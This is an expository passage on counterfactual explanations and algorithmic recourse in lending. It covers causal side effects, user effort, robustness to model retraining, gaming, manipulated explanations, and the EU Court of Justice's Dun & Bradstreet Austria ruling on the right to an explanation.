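In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) distinguish features that never change, such as race, from features that can change but that nobody can set directly, such as a credit score. A bank balance is actionable because its owner can deposit money. A search for recourse can exclude features people cannot act on and restrict others, for example by allowing age only to increase.

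An actionable feature can correspond to several different actions. "Increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, working more hours or finding a new job, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Suppose a lender would accept either $5,000 more income or six more months in the same job. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant might as well wait. Someone who needs the money now and could move to a better-paid job needs different advice.

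People can also overshoot the values given in a counterfactual, and the new values may not lead to the decision they wanted. For example, a model might favour applicants who have been in their job for two to four years over those who have stayed five or more, so someone who waits too long would be refused again.

### When one change moves another

In an example from Barocas and colleagues, an applicant reaches the recommended income by changing jobs, but this resets their length of employment and they are still on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The explanation did not mention length of employment because that feature did not have to change. The same could happen to our applicant, who would have got the loan with an income of 2.7. If they move to another city for a better-paid job and spend half their savings on the move, their new form has an income of 2.7 and savings of 0.5. The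 score is 8.1 + 2 − 12 = −1.9, and the lender refuses again.

Side effects can also make recourse easier. Karimi and colleagues imagine someone with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, whom a lender scores with the formula

score = salary + 5 × balance − 225,000

The score is −25,000. A salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000 would bring it to zero. But suppose that people in this person's position save 30 per cent of their salary. We can then work out the effect of a raise in three steps:

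1. Find what is particular to this person. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so they have $2,500 more than the rule predicts.
2. Set the salary to its new value, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. The balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

The score is now zero, so a $10,000 raise achieves the same result as a $25,000 raise. Karimi and colleagues therefore propose searching for the action that takes the least effort, accounting for its consequences, instead of the nearest input.

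They also tried this on German credit data. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual meant waiting until he was 38. Their method recommended applying a year later and borrowing 800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. By their measure, this took 42 per cent less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, the actions taken from nearest counterfactuals required on average 39 per cent more effort than the recommended ones with one type of model and 65 per cent more with another.

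These savings depend on the causal model being correct, since it both chose the actions and predicted their effects. Such a model can easily be wrong. The equation in the salary example omits time. Someone who puts aside 30 per cent of $75,000 adds $22,500 to their account every year, so they would have the extra $5,000 within three months without any raise.

### Which changes people would choose

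A causal model can predict what an action will do, but not how hard a particular person will find it. In the pilot study mentioned earlier, by Choudhury and colleagues, 20 people chose the nearer of two changes in 63.81 per cent of cases. The researchers had selected pairs for which closeness and their own estimate of difficulty favoured different changes, so the figure might differ for ordinary pairs. Their estimate predicted people's choices less well than closeness did, partly because people disagreed about what was difficult. One participant ranked credit score second of five features, and another ranked it last.

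In the main study, 41 people each took part in two interviews of about an hour. The first interview provided the personal weights described earlier. In the second, the interviewers kept increasing the preferred change until the participant rejected it. One person would not consider advice that required a credit score above 780, because that would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out raising their income by more than 20 per cent without changing jobs.

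Choudhury and colleagues combined the two findings in a model of personal effort. It discards any option that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the option with the smallest weighted change. The interviews covered 369 scenarios, but both options were within the person's limits in only 32. The model predicted the person's choice in 27 of those 32 (84.37 per cent). The researchers acknowledge that they built the model from the same study, so it may fit new people less well. Participants also only imagined needing a loan, so nobody had to carry out a change.

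A lender could use the limits without any statistics by asking applicants what they are prepared to do and searching within that.

### After the lender retrains

Our applicant may need a year to save up to 2.3, which would give a score of 0.2 under the present formula. If the lender has retrained the model by then and the constant has changed from −12 to −12.3, the score will be −0.1. Minimal changes are fragile because they stop just past the decision boundary. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) proves under simplified assumptions that smaller changes are more likely to fail when the model changes. In the paper's experiments, retraining on new data invalidated from none to all of the recommended changes. On bail records from 1978 and 1980, it invalidated 91 per cent of the counterfactuals for a small neural network and 0.1 per cent for a larger one.

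Several newer methods look for changes that will still work if the model changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested them all against the same eight kinds of model change, such as retraining on a different sample or using a network of a different size. The table gives results for HELOC, the home-loan data set. Distance is the average change per feature, scaled by the median absolute deviation.

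| Method | Protection against model changes | Still valid (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | None | 52.1 | 0.44 |
| Nearest real example | None intended | 83.1 | 0.86 |
| APΔS | Tests random small changes to the weights | 94.7 | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | Tests a set of 32 retrained models | 97.8 | 0.92 |
| RNCE | Proves validity for all small changes to the weights | 99.2 | 0.95 |
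| RobX | Moves towards real examples where the output is stable | 100.0 | 0.96 |

Nearly half of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method failed when the models changed, although even the most disruptive kinds of model change altered only about 5 per cent of ordinary predictions. RobX's counterfactuals still worked almost every time on all four data sets in the study, but on HELOC they required people to change about twice as much.

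On breast cancer data, only 11 per cent of APΔS's counterfactuals remained valid when the researchers retrained the network from a different random starting point, although the method compares well in this table. Its guarantee covers small changes to the existing weights, and a new start can produce very different weights even if most predictions stay the same. Other guarantees have similar conditions. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) bounds the risk for a model change of a given size, and *ElliCE* (2026) finds inputs that are valid for every model in an approximate set of equally accurate ones. An applicant cannot know whether the lender's next model will meet either condition.

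The lender could take on the risk instead. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues argued the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who made the recommended change would get the loan even if the model had since changed. This protects the applicant without asking for a larger change, but it could oblige the lender to approve people who have only learned how to get a better score.

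### A better score without a better applicant

People can sometimes raise their credit score by opening dummy credit card accounts, which does not improve their ability to repay (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*). *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, which reverses the model's decision, from improvement, which changes the actual outcome the model is meant to predict. It describes advice that brings only acceptance as a recommendation to fool the predictor.

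If enough people follow such advice, it can stop working. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that screens applicants for software jobs. Its model favours applicants who have a master's degree or are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree teaches software engineering. GitHub activity is usually a sign of skill, but free tools can generate it automatically. Once many applicants use these tools, a retrained model will learn that the activity no longer indicates skill, and people who followed the advice may be rejected again.

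König and colleagues simulated this with several artificial data sets and one based on real college students, where the model predicted first-year grades. They retrained each model on data, a third of which came from people who had followed its advice. For the college students, the acceptance rate among those people dropped by nearly 80 per cent when the advice came from ordinary counterfactuals or the method of Karimi and colleagues. It did not drop when the advice was limited to actions likely to bring real improvement. The researchers deliberately made gaming the model easier than real improvement in every simulation, so the results show that such advice can fail badly but do not indicate how often this happens.

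Advice to get a degree can make a degree a weaker sign of skill if the people who follow it tend to lack some unrecorded quality, such as the ability to work independently. In one constructed case, the model began rejecting everyone with a degree after people who had followed the advice made up a fifth of its training data.

The lender can try to anticipate all this when it trains the model. Avasarala and colleagues prove that if people respond weakly enough to advice, repeated retraining converges to a model that further retraining would not change. In their experiments on credit data, models that incorporated causal information gave people less incentive to game them. But the lender would need to know which features cause repayment and which are only correlated with it, and the training data alone may not be enough to determine that.

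### Who picks the explanation

Because many changes are valid, whoever gives the explanation can choose one that suits them. A bank that sells savings accounts might prefer to tell our applicant about savings rather than income. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that has to decide which interest rate the explanation should aim for. The lender could pick the most profitable rate, and the customer might never learn that a different change would have led to a cheaper loan.

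Giving people several explanations would limit this power, but it could also reveal the model. In our example, two explanations are enough. Savings of 2.25 with an income of 1, and savings of 1 with an income of 2.67, are both on the decision boundary. Because the boundary is a straight line, anyone with both points could work out the rest of it and predict every decision the lender makes.

A dishonest lender could go further and rig the model, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021). They considered an auditor who checks whether refused men and women need equally large changes to get a loan. Searches that follow the gradient can stop at a local minimum, and the researchers trained models to exploit this. For a man's real data, the search found a large change, about the same size as for women. After a tiny fixed alteration to his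 data, it found a much smaller one. In one example, the alteration was half a year in age.

The auditor would see equal treatment, while the lender could secretly add the alteration to men's data and offer them easier terms. On loan and crime data, the changes required of the favoured group became 2 to 20 times smaller, and the models were no less accurate. Slack and colleagues found that manipulation was harder when the search started from randomly shifted points, when it could change fewer features, and when the models were simpler. A search guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual should also expose the manipulation, because the easy change is close to the man's real data too.

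### The right to an explanation in European law

A counterfactual can sometimes help people who contest a decision to show that it was wrong. If the lender had mistakenly recorded our applicant's savings as 1 instead of 2.5, the figure of 2.3 would prove that the mistake decided the outcome.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactuals could meet the regulation's requirements without disclosing the model. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the right exists and partly endorsed their idea.

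The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court found that the company had not explained the rating properly. The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. When she tried to enforce the ruling, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

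On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so that they can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A bare record of a network's calculations therefore does not qualify, even though it is the fullest explanation available.

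The Court added that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not require one. It did not specify how many variations the company should give, whether they should be the smallest, or who should choose them. It also held that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. Several variations would come closer to meeting that requirement than a single minimal change, which may not be enough because someone told only "savings of 2.3" would not learn that the lender also used income.

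Companies cannot avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. They must show the disputed information to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, notes that the ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

Credit law in the United States uses a different comparison. Lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, usually no more than four. Barocas and colleagues describe one official suggestion, which is to cite the factors where the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. Suppose those people have an average income of 2 and average savings of 1.6. Our applicant is 3 points behind them on income and 2.4 points behind on savings, so the lender would give income as the main reason, although the smallest summed change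 is to savings. The lender also need not say how much more income would have been enough, or even that the income was too low.

### Unlawful reasons that fact and foil share

Suppose the lender's formula is instead

score = 3 × income + 4 × savings − 9

with a further 3 points off for members of an ethnic minority. Our applicant belongs to the minority and again scores −5. As before, savings of 2.3 would be enough, and an explanation would give exactly the same advice. It would not mention ethnicity, because the penalty is common to fact and foil: the successful version of the applicant loses the same 3 points.

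If we let the search change ethnicity, that change alone would raise the score only to −2, which is still a refusal. So it would be false to tell the applicant that they would have got the loan if they had not belonged to the minority. But the penalty still harms them, because they need 1.25 more in savings, while someone outside the minority with the same finances would need only 0.5 more.

For a member of the minority with an income of 2 and savings of 1, the penalty does decide the outcome, because the score is −2 with it and would be 1 without it. A search for recourse would still not reveal this, because it leaves out features that people cannot change. Leaving them out makes an explanation useful as advice, but it can also remove the fact that someone would need to contest the decision. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals could therefore hide a decision's dependence on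 race, and even mislead people into thinking that the outcome was under their control.

A minimal change can thus reveal an unlawful reason only if the search is allowed to alter the relevant feature and altering it is the smallest way to change the output. Changing that feature alone and comparing the scores is more reliable, and would show the 3-point penalty for both applicants. This test fails if the model never uses ethnicity but penalises districts where the minority lives. An investigator would then have to compare the scores of many people with similar finances.

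CK could not have made that comparison from her own data. The Vienna court's expert had wanted the company to list the scores it calculated over the six months before and after hers. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, a company must first send protected data about other people to a court or authority, so an applicant who suspects discrimination may depend on officials to look for it.
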